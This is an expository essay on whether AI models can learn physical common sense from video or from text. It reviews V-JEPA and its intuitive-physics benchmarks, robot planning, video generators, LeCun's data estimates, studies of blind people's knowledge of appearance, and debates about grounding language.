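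### What V-JEPA learned

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three benchmarks without further training. IntPhys uses simple computer animations, GRASP uses simulated scenes that cover ten physical principles, and InfLevel-lab uses real filmed scenes. V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab.

They compared it with VideoMAEv2, which learns from hidden patches in much the same way but predicts their pixels, and with two models that write text, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three did only slightly better than untrained networks. The comparison is not quite fair to the text models. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to choose in 10% to 15% of cases, for example by answering that both videos were plausible, and the researchers counted these as errors. They also said the result did not prove that such models could never learn intuitive physics.

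To find out where the knowledge came from, the team trained smaller versions on different videos. Training only on Something-Something, the clips of people handling objects, gave scores near chance. HowTo100M, the instructional videos that Miech and colleagues collected, gave the best scores. After training on only 128 hours of HowTo100M, repeated many times, the network still chose correctly in more than 70% of the IntPhys pairs for each principle. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a machine can learn intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge.

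On IntPhys, the smaller V-JEPA got 86% right for object permanence, against 51% for untrained networks. On GRASP, it got 98% for support, against 58% for untrained networks. The 58% suggests that some of these pairs contain clues unrelated to physics. For colour changes, collisions and solid objects passing through each other, V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues suspected that collisions were too rare in the training videos, or that a learner might need to push objects itself.

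V-JEPA also did better than people on a larger private version of IntPhys. The best model was wrong on under 0.3% of video pairs, while people recruited online were wrong on 12.5% to 30%, depending on the principle tested. The gap was much smaller for single videos, where the model was wrong on 19% to 30% and people on 24% to 38%. Babies notice such events, so people may have made these errors because the animations were hard to make out or because they were careless.

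### A harder test

Several of the same researchers then built a more difficult benchmark. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made 1,416 videos with Unreal Engine, software for making video games. The scenes have realistic lighting and shadows, and the camera sometimes turns away from an object and back again, as a person might. They test four principles:

- Permanence: objects continue to exist when hidden.
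- Immutability: objects keep their shape and structure.
- Continuity: objects move along unbroken paths.
- Solidity: objects don't pass through each other.

Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and the ball either changes direction or carries straight on. Carrying straight on is possible only without the brick. Because the same path is right in one version and wrong in another, a model gains no advantage from rating one kind of path as unlikely in general.

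Three people rated each video, and their majority vote was right for 96.4% of the main videos. Most models scored close to chance.

| Model | What it learned to predict | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main videos | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Embeddings | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Embeddings | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos | Video, as a generator | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
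| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text, with video as input | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | Text, with video as input | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People | – | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

*All scores are from Bordes and colleagues.*

The main scores are generous because, for most models, they are the best of about a dozen settings. The researchers ran the models on the held-out videos once. However, the text-writing models in the table all date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

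The table also weakens the case against predicting video in full. Cosmos, a video generator, scored 85.4% on the original IntPhys, almost as high as V-JEPA 2. VideoMAEv2's poor score there may therefore be due more to that model than to predicting pixels in general. V-JEPA 2 scored 11 points lower on IntPhys than V-JEPA, despite training on about ten times as many videos.

The cause of V-JEPA's fall from 98.3% to 53.8% is uncertain. Bordes and colleagues think memory is a notable part of the explanation. The version of V-JEPA that Garrido and colleagues used handles three or four seconds of video at a time, and IntPhys 2 hides objects for longer than earlier benchmarks did. Once the frames showing an object are no longer in the model's input, it can't detect that the object has vanished. But scores were also near chance with a fixed camera, the setting closest to the older tests.

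One possible reason is that internet video is the wrong kind to learn from. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* by training V-JEPA on 472 hours of head-camera recordings from three children, including the boy whose recordings Vong and colleagues used to teach a network words. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for V-JEPA 2, which was trained on 1.7 million hours of mostly internet video, and 54% for a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of HowTo100M. Neither much more video nor video from a child's viewpoint helped much.

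Su and colleagues suggest that the recordings fall short because they leave out action. A child can relate each movement of her head and hands to what she then sees, while the recordings contain only the pictures. They also acknowledge that 472 hours is far less than a child sees, so the experiment does not show what a full childhood of video would teach.

### Planning with a robot arm

One version of V-JEPA 2 does receive actions. Assran and colleagues first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, without text or information about anyone's intentions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. For each frame, this predictor receives the arm's position and next movement, and predicts the embedding of the next frame. Some of the recorded attempts failed, which is useful for learning what a movement does.

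The result is a world model called V-JEPA 2-AC. To use it, a person supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a plate. The software looks for the movement a that makes this number as small as possible:

distance(a) = ‖P(a, s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here, s is the arm's current position, z is the embedding of what the camera shows now and z_goal is the embedding of the goal picture. The software predicts the results of 800 random movements, keeps the movements whose results are closest to the goal, tries 800 more like them, and does this ten times. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan.

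Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model trained on more than a million robot recordings to turn pictures directly into movements.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
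| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

In one of the laboratories, the researchers also adapted Cosmos, a model trained on 20 million hours of video, to plan in the same way. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement and never picked up and placed the cup or the box, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos had trained on more than ten times as much video, so the difference probably comes from how the models learn, though Cosmos was also so slow that it had far fewer trial movements to choose from.

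The robot needed a lot of help from people. For picking up and placing, they gave it three pictures in order: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. The model's predictions got worse the further ahead they went, so it would have struggled to plan the whole task without the intermediate pictures. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

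V-JEPA 2 learned only from its errors on the removed patches, so the embeddings of the visible patches carried little information about what was where. In V-JEPA 2.1, Mur-Labadia and colleagues also count errors on the visible patches. On its own, this change helped the model locate objects but cut its accuracy on Something-Something from 72.8% to 62.5%. Applying the training loss at several depths inside the encoder recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, and larger models and more data raised accuracy to 77.7%. A robot using V-JEPA 2.1 grasped objects 20% more often than one using V-JEPA 2-AC.

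Balestriero's LeWAM learns its embeddings, predictions and movements together instead of in stages. Compared with earlier JEPA models, it raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of object contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. *LeWorldModel* (2026) applies the baby test to a related model in three simple simulated worlds. The model's surprise consistently rose when an object jumped to a random place. These jumps are far easier to detect than the hidden violations in IntPhys 2.

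### What video generators show

The other evidence comes from video generators, whose films people can inspect directly. A convincing film of a glass shattering may show only that the generator has learned what shattering usually looks like, not that it has learned the physics.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), by Saman Motamed and colleagues, introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that tests physical understanding separately from visual realism. It uses films of real experiments with solid objects, liquids, light, magnets and heat. A video model receives the start of each film and generates the rest, which software compares with what really happened. The researchers concluded that models may be able to learn certain physical principles from observation alone, but that significant challenges remained.

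Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the original researchers, audited the original benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* and revised 57.6% of the samples and more than a third of the written prompts. They then ranked six generators on the old and new versions. The agreement between the rankings was 0.46, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so roughly four of the 15 pairs of generators changed order. Small differences between generators on the original benchmark therefore mean little.

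In *How far is video generation from world model*, Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether generators learn physical laws. They trained generators on simulated films of simple shapes that moved, fell and collided according to known equations, so they could check every result exactly. The generators were accurate on new films whose speeds and sizes fell within the range of the training films, and failed outside it. In unfamiliar cases, they tended to imitate the closest training example, matching it by colour first, then size, speed and shape, even though colour has no effect on how the shapes move.

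These were small generators trained from scratch on narrow material, so the result may not extend to a commercial system trained on a large share of the internet's video. That video may include so many speeds and sizes that few everyday cases fall outside its range. The system would then be useful for everyday scenes even if it had never learned a physical law.

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) argues that video models are on the way to becoming general tools for vision, as language models did for text. The researchers tested Google's video generator Veo 3 on 62 visual tasks, from finding the edges of objects to solving mazes, "zero-shot", meaning without training it for the particular task. For each task, they gave it a picture and a written instruction, had it make 12 eight-second videos and counted how many solved the task.

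Some of Veo's success may come from the language model that rewrites the prompt before Veo makes a video. The researchers accept that this model probably solved some of the tasks. They treated the two models as one system, but checked that Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve key tasks on its own. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem about physics. If the prompt mentions a falling apple, nobody can tell from the video whether the apple falls because the model has learned anything about gravity.

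*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) is more cautious. The researchers tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning, generating six videos per prompt, and found "some potential". They also had to relax their grading because most video models could not reliably keep the camera still when told to.

### General expectations or familiar footage

Researchers have not settled whether these systems learn general expectations about objects or only the look of familiar scenes. The best evidence for general expectations comes from V-JEPA, which learned from videos of real people and still scored 98% on IntPhys, a test whose animations look nothing like those videos. V-JEPA also succeeded after only 128 hours of training video, which makes it less likely that it memorised scenes.

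The counterevidence is that the ability was uneven. A child who knows that a ball can't pass through a wall still knows it in a new room or after turning her head. V-JEPA failed at solidity even on the older benchmarks, and V-JEPA 2 was only slightly above chance on IntPhys 2. Garrido and colleagues' explanation, that collisions were too rare in training, implies that the network learns each regularity separately from many examples. This is closer to what Kang and colleagues found in generators than to a general idea of solid objects.

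Another possibility is that the models hold more knowledge than the surprise test detects. Su and colleagues found that the surprise curves for the possible and impossible videos in a pair were nearly the same, so a little noise could decide which had the higher average. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's embeddings as input, without changing the model. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes of three video generators and several encoders all scored between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2, and that the generators did about as well as the encoders. Probes of the compressed video that the generators start from scored at chance, so the information arose inside the generators.

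*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports a similar result for V-JEPA 2. A simple probe identified a clip's visual style, out of four, with about 98% accuracy, but separated possible from impossible events with only about 58% accuracy. The two tasks are not equally hard, so the figures don't measure how much the model knows about each. V-JEPA 2 beat VideoMAEv2 and a baseline that used only colours and changes between frames. So the embeddings contain some physical information, but far less than a person would need to score 96%.

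An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping the training videos the same and changing only how many seconds of video the model can hold at once. If the score on IntPhys 2 rose sharply, memory was the obstacle and the model had already learned what to expect of objects. If the score stayed near 55%, the problem would probably be the training or the method.

### Connecting predictions to language

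V-JEPA trained on HowTo100M, and V-JEPA 2 also trained on videos that Zellers and colleagues had gathered for MERLOT Reserve. Both models therefore learned from the narrated video that the older plan relies on, but without the audio. V-JEPA 2 may have learned about cups, but it hasn't learned the word "cup", so its knowledge has to be connected to a system that has learned language before it can help with language.

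Assran and colleagues attached a video encoder to a trained language model with about 8 billion connections, using the standard method. The system answered 84.0% of questions correctly on PerceptionTest, a benchmark about what happens in short videos, and set records for its size on several others. This surprised some researchers, because most had assumed that a video encoder must be trained alongside text to work well with a language model. On a stricter test of physical understanding, which scores questions in matched pairs, the system scored only 44.5%.

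*VL-JEPA* (2025), from Meta and three universities, predicts the embedding of an answer rather than its words, and a small separate network turns the embedding into text only when needed. Most models that answer questions about pictures write the answer one token at a time, so they have to learn separately that "the lamp went off" and "the room went dark" may both be right. In VL-JEPA, the embeddings of these two answers can be close together. With the same vision encoder and training data, VL-JEPA did better than a standard model while training half as many parameters. On streaming video, it could also produce text about 2.85 times less often with similar results.

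Of these systems, VL-JEPA comes closest to Harnad's idea of attaching names to things a system has learned to tell apart. But it learns from existing text paired with pictures, so it inherits whatever the text contains.

Robot researchers are trying similar combinations. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) describes two of them. VLA-JEPA adds embedding prediction to a model already trained on text and images, and JEPA-WAM starts its predictor from Alibaba's language model Qwen. *V-JEPA Policy* itself uses no language model and trains its predictor from scratch on top of a frozen video encoder. V-JEPA 2-AC still takes its goals as pictures, and Assran and colleagues leave goals expressed in words to future work.

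All of these systems use language to ask about video or to direct a robot. None of the reported results measure whether learning to predict how objects behave improves a model's command of language without video. A direct test would give a language model text-only questions about spills, stacks and hidden objects, before and after connecting it to an encoder like V-JEPA 2. The first score would matter as much as the difference, because a model can learn a good deal of physical common sense from text alone.

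## Whether text can stand in for seeing

LeCun's best-known argument that text cannot teach a machine enough about the physical world is a sum. LeCun (2024) showed it on a lecture slide at Harvard. A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, which at two bytes each come to 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person who read for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish them. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each of the child's eyes sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and LeCun allowed ten bytes a second for each fibre, or 20 megabytes a second for both eyes:

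16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 megabytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By these figures, the child has taken in more than fifty times as much data as the model, and passed the model's total after about 300 waking hours.

By 2026 that lead had gone. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that LeCun told an audience in Paris that all the text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a child of four has seen about the same amount. The figure for text had risen fivefold and the child's had fallen about tenfold, which is the result if both eyes together send 2 megabytes a second:

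16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

### How much the eye sends

The lower rate is closer to what biologists have measured. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig retinas while showing them films of natural movement. Cells of each type sent an average of 6 to 13 bits a second, and the roughly 100,000 cells in one eye together sent about 875,000. A human eye has about ten times as many of these cells, so Live Science puts its output at roughly 10 million bits a second. That is about ten bits a second for each fibre, whereas LeCun's slide had ten bytes, or eighty bits. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Koch and colleagues counted each cell's information separately, although neighbouring cells partly repeat one another.

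The total also depends on where it is measured. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate that the light-detecting cone cells in one eye could pass on 1.6 billion bits a second, and that one optic nerve could carry at most about 100 million. They estimate that a person's behaviour depends on about 10 of those bits a second.

| Point of measurement | Bytes per second | Over 16,000 waking hours | Source |
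|---|---|---|---|
| Cone cells, both eyes | 400 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ bytes | Zheng and Meister |
| Optic nerves, upper limit | 25 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes | Zheng and Meister |
| Optic nerves, 2024 slide | 20 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | LeCun |
| Optic nerves, scaled up from guinea pigs | 2.5 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes | Live Science |
| Behaviour | 1.25 | 7.2 × 10⁷ bytes | Zheng and Meister |

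The estimate for behaviour comes from tasks whose possible outcomes can be counted. A good typist copies two words a second, at about five letters each. Because English is so predictable, each letter adds only about one bit, so the typist works at 10 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record-holder took about 5.5 seconds to memorise which of roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements the cube was in, a rate of 12 bits a second. At the pace of a champion memoriser, a person who learned around the clock for a hundred years would take in less than four gigabytes.

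LeCun's argument would fail if 10 bits a second were the right measure of what a child learns from. Measured the same way, the text would also shrink, since 10¹⁴ letters of English at one bit each hold only about 1.25 × 10¹³ bytes. That would still be about 170,000 times what the child had absorbed.

But the figure describes performance on a task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it includes only differences that change the outcome, so pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing. Someone watching a cook may learn what browning butter looks like without doing anything that reveals it. Zheng and Meister anticipated this objection and answered it with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, and their brains partly rewired to match. Even if the rewiring had been perfect,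 the kittens would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This is a fair estimate for a simple statistic such as the angle of edges, but we can infer little from it about how many bits a child needs to learn what thousands of kinds of object look like and how they behave.

### Redundancy and inheritance

Most of the bytes that reach the eye repeat earlier ones. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives over a hundred megabytes at the lower rate, and nearly all of it could be predicted from the first second. Lex Fridman raised a version of this objection with LeCun in March 2024, suggesting that language is already compressed and so holds more knowledge per byte. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun replies that language is only an approximate record of what people perceive and imagine, and that most human knowledge comes from dealing with the physical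 world.

He has another reply, recorded in Le's notes on the argument in *Model Distillation* (2025). Video is more redundant than text, but self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because the visible parts of the data have to contain clues to the hidden ones. Pure static has no redundancy, so a network can learn nothing from it. This is a good answer to the objection that video is repetitive, but it also undermines the sum, because if repetition is what makes data useful, the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn.

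A further objection is that children do not start from nothing. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021) uses networks trained on about 1,300 hours (54 days) of natural video to estimate how much video they would need to match people at naming the objects in ImageNet photographs. The estimates ranged from a million to a billion years, depending on the algorithm. Such a long extrapolation can't be taken literally, and algorithms have improved since. But a child learns to name objects in a few years, so the child must have something that those networks lacked.

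Part of it may be inherited. Zheng and Meister put an upper limit of about 0.8 gigabytes on what the human genome could specify about the brain, far less than 10¹⁴ bytes. Inheritance could still matter a lot, because a short set of instructions can describe a very good learner. The rest may come from acting, touching and hearing, which silent recordings leave out, as *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) points out.

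The same gap exists for words. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 20,000 years of human reading, while a child learns to talk from a few years of conversation. Frank (2023) considers several explanations. One is that children connect language to their other experiences, while a language model has to work out what the world is like from a single stream of mostly text. Another is that adults simplify their speech for children and respond to what they say. The first explanation supports the view that seeing helps, but neither implies that a machine trained on that much text must fall short.

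### What people blind from birth know

A person blind from birth gets none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation. But blind people practise law and prove theorems, so sight is not necessary for human-level work that can be delivered through a keyboard, at least for a learner with a human brain. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) makes a similar point about language, which blind children learn largely without difficulty, although it cites studies linking vision to faster learning. Blind children still hear, touch and move, so their success doesn't show that a learner could do without every sense.

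Colour is the clearest test of what language alone can teach, because it can only be seen. The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person might learn the sentence "marigolds are yellow" and suppose that yellow was a texture.

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people. Each participant sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, the match between blind and sighted people's piles was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made a pile of pink animals (pigs and flamingos) and a pile of black and white ones (pandas, zebras, skunks and killer whales). Blind people's colour piles showed no such pattern.

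When blind and sighted people ranked animals by size, the two groups' average rankings were nearly identical, but individual blind people agreed less with a reference ranking (50%, compared with 81% for sighted people). For example, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

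The colour result is surprising, because colour was the easiest of the three properties for sighted people to put into words. If blind people had learned about animals by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour and worst on shape. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out an animal's looks from what kind of animal it is. For example, they can infer that a crow has feathers and wings because it is a bird. Blind participants gave bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. This method fails for colour, because knowing that an animal is a mammal tells you little about its colour.

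Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis disputed this reasoning in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals* (2019). They counted how often colours occurred with each of the 30 animals in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the animals, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one. People say "white elephant" more often than "grey elephant", for example. Only 25% of all the mentions gave the typical colour. Blind people might therefore have relied on descriptions after all and been misled by them. Ostarek and colleagues added that blind people must also learn from language which animals are birds, so inferring from an animal's kind is hard to separate from learning from words.

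This is a direct measurement of reporting bias, and it supports the video route's premise that people seldom say what everyone can see. The same bias limits what transcripts of speech can contribute. Encyclopaedias and children's books do say that elephants are grey, which is presumably why language models trained on writing get the colour right.

Later experiments found that blind people's knowledge of colour goes beyond a list of facts. The US National Eye Institute (2021) describes work at Johns Hopkins University in which people born blind understood, as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. By contrast, blind people have to learn from others that school buses are yellow, and most know this.

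Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), asked blind and sighted people how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Half were things that work better in many colours, such as a fairy tale book, and half were things for which colour is useless or distracting, such as an instruction manual. Nineteen people blind from birth gave more colours to the first kind, by the same margin as sighted people. An individual blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with the average of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for an individual sighted person. The two groups gave different reasons. For example, a sighted participant remembered owning colourful fairy tale books, while a blind participant reasoned that the books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

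The knowledge people miss without sight is mostly fine detail. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind and sighted people share most of their knowledge about objects and animals but differ in detail, most of all for animals. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found the lowest agreement on how similar two birds are, such as a crow and a dove. Still, the brains of people born blind had distinct patterns of activity for animals.

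In these studies, blind people infer what things look like from words, using general knowledge about what the things are for and how nature groups them. This matters for the necessity claim because a machine could in principle do the same, if text gave it that knowledge.

### The octopus on the cable

In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that text could not stand in for seeing. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and telegraphing each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and after a while it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

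The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks for an opinion, the octopus can send something like B's usual praise for new ideas. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller thought this would expose the octopus, because it cannot work out how to use things it knows nothing about.

Bender and Koller's argument depends largely on their definitions. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains that they define meaning as a set of pairs, each made up of an expression and the communicative intent behind it. The intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it concerns things outside language. A learner that receives only expressions is missing half of every pair, so by this definition it cannot learn meaning from them. Their prediction that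 the octopus will fail in conversation is the part of the argument that could turn out to be false. *On Degrees of Freedom* discusses whether the octopus should serve as a test of understanding in the way Turing's game does, and notes that Bender and Koller put no conditions on the two speakers. The outcome depends heavily on what speaker A asks.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, spells out the analogy behind the story, in which the octopus stands for language models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3. The analogy is weakest on the amount of text. The octopus overhears two people who may never have mentioned bears, while a language model trains on the writing of many millions, including hunters, carpenters and park rangers. Bender and Koller got useless replies when they tried their bear message on GPT-2, but later models trained on far more text can answer it with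 practical advice.

Another reply draws on Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. A learner could predict the messages by storing billions of separate regularities about which words follow which, but it would be more compact to represent the two islands, palm trees and people the messages describe. Training rewards good prediction, and the model has a limited number of connections, so training may favour the more compact solution. This doesn't prove that a given model has found it.

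*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that critics treat "understanding" as one thing. If the word means acting in the world on instructions, a language model alone obviously cannot do it, because that also takes motor skills linked to words. Text is obviously enough if understanding means knowing how the parts of a language relate. The paper argues that a model could in principle master language about as well as a person does. On this reading, Bender and Koller are right that the octopus would fail if it had to build the coconut catapult, but they have not shown whether it could explain one.

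*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) mathematically analyzes a learner that never encounters the things expressions refer to, but can find out which expressions a text asserts to be equal, as when a line of computer code requires two values to match. If each expression has the same value wherever it appears, these assertions are enough to reproduce the relations of meaning among the expressions. If an expression's value can change with its context, then for some languages no algorithm can do this. Ordinary language is full of such expressions, including "here" and "it". This limit applies to perfect reproduction in the worst case, so a model subject to it could still be right about nearly every sentence people write.

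LeCun's version of the necessity claim is looser than Bender and Koller's. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that this reality could be simulated.

### What models recover from text

Bender and Koller's octopus never sees the islands. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested what happens when a text-trained model is given a few examples linking words to positions or colours. Each position example showed a grid of typed characters with one square marked, along with the word for its position, such as "left". After about twenty examples, the model had to name positions whose words had not appeared in them, such as "right". For colours, the examples paired names with red, green and blue values, and the model had to name colours from other values.

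The smaller models, including versions of GPT-2, struggled. The largest version of GPT-3 learned the words in the examples and extended them to several others. When Patel and Pavlick changed the worlds so that their structure no longer matched the usual relations among the words, the model did worse. So GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how the words for directions or colours relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect them to a world. This may help explain why developers can add vision to an already trained language model. The test is weaker evidence about sensation, because GPT-3 received colours as triples of numbers rather than seeing them, and the internet contains many tables pairing such triples with names.

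Other researchers have found the same structure without giving the models examples. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which text-only models recovered aspects of how people perceive colours, such as red being closer to orange than to green.

Hauptman and colleagues also put their questions about colourful objects to GPT-4. Like the people they tested, it gave more colours to fairy tale books than to instruction manuals. Its correlation with individual people was about 0.5, whether they were blind or sighted, which is lower than the correlation between the two human groups. The researchers also compared how many more colours the storybook in each pair had than the manual. On this measure GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people (0.23). This pattern would make sense if GPT-4 and blind people both depend on language, although Hauptman and colleagues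 think the two learn from it in partly different ways.

In the largest comparison, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words on scales psychologists had used with people. Some scales measure feeling, such as how pleasant a word is. Others measure how much people experience what the word names through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the models' ratings and the average human ratings, where 1 means both put the words in the same order.

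| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models did better on feelings than on the senses. GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to sight, and Xu and colleagues suggested this was because it was trained on images. *The Grounding Gap* reports that the 2025 version of their work reached the same main result, with strong agreement outside the senses and weaker agreement within them.

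The claim about images is much less secure. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI did not disclose, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 also matched individual people's taste ratings about as well as people matched one another, which GPT-3.5 did not, and pictures are a poor source of information about taste. A better command of text could explain that improvement, and perhaps some of the others. Hauptman and colleagues describe the GPT-4 they tested as trained only on text, while Xu and colleagues credit GPT-4's success to pictures. The two studies may have used different versions, but since OpenAI hasn't published the details, GPT-4 is weak evidence for either side.

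Ratings also measure a narrow kind of knowledge. A model can learn from text that people associate "lemon" with taste without being able to predict how sour a particular lemon will be. *The Grounding Gap* used a more open task, listing the properties of a concept. It repeated two such psychology experiments on 21 language models and found that the models differed greatly and consistently from people in how they tied abstract concepts to experience. When the researchers looked inside two of Google's Gemma 3 models, they found internal features related to the senses, feelings and social life. So the models had learned something about these kinds of experience, but used it differently from people when they described abstract concepts.

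Practical questions about objects are a better guide to whether text teaches common sense. PIQA, a benchmark that Yonatan Bisk, Rowan Zellers and others released in 2019, includes questions such as whether to apply eyeshadow with a cotton swab or a toothpick if you have no brush. Each question has two options, so guessing gives 50%. People got 95% right, and the best language model of the time got 77%. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on text alone, got about 83% the following year after being given a few examples. OpenAI's checks suggested that some of the test material might have been in GPT-3's training data, so the gain may be smaller than it looks. Still, a much larger model did learn more of this knowledge from text.

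### Whether the two kinds of model converge

If text and pictures both record the same world, good enough models of either might end up representing it in the same way. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that this is happening. They ran pictures from Wikipedia through vision models and the pictures' captions through language models. For each item, they listed the nearest neighbours of its picture embedding and of its caption embedding, and counted the overlap. For example, a picture of a lighthouse might be close to pictures of harbours, and its caption close to captions about harbours.

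The overlap grew as the language models got better at predicting text, even though they had never processed a picture. This is the most direct evidence that learning from text pushes a network towards the same organisation as learning from sight.

The alignment between language and vision models was still small. The best score was about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means that all the neighbours are the same, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. The choice of material may also have raised the score. Wikipedia captions are written to describe their pictures, so they match them more closely than a cook's talk matches what her hands are doing, and people choose which things to photograph and write about. Huh and colleagues accept that some information exists in only one form. For example, a description can't convey exactly what a particular face looks like,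 and a photograph can't show that a promise was broken. They predict that models will converge on what text and pictures have in common. The dispute is over how much of the physical world that shared part covers, and a score of 0.16 can't settle it.

### What pictures add to language

The evidence so far concerns how much a model can learn about the visible world without seeing it. The reverse question is whether seeing makes a model better at language, as advocates of the video route expect.

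The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on an amount of text closer to what a child hears. Its second edition, in 2024, capped training at 100 million words, which a child would still take at least fourteen years to hear. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* describes a new track in which contestants trained models on text paired with images, partly to explore how vision might help a learner acquire language. No entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models, even though the best text-only methods improved a good deal that year.

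One reason may be that many of the tests concern grammar. Pictures show little about word order, tense or agreement. A photograph of keys on a cabinet, for example, doesn't help anyone learn that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" rather than "is". Blind children's success with language also suggests that grammar does not depend on sight.

In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023), Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas trained several kinds of language model on different amounts of data, with and without pictures. They then tested how well each model had learned which words are similar and what properties they imply. Pictures made learning more efficient, but almost only when there was little text, and the information in the surrounding words sometimes cancelled out the advantage. Models that relied mainly on pictures still learned different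 things about words from those that relied mainly on text. The researchers attributed the limited benefit of pictures to current methods, which they said fail to combine the two sources well.

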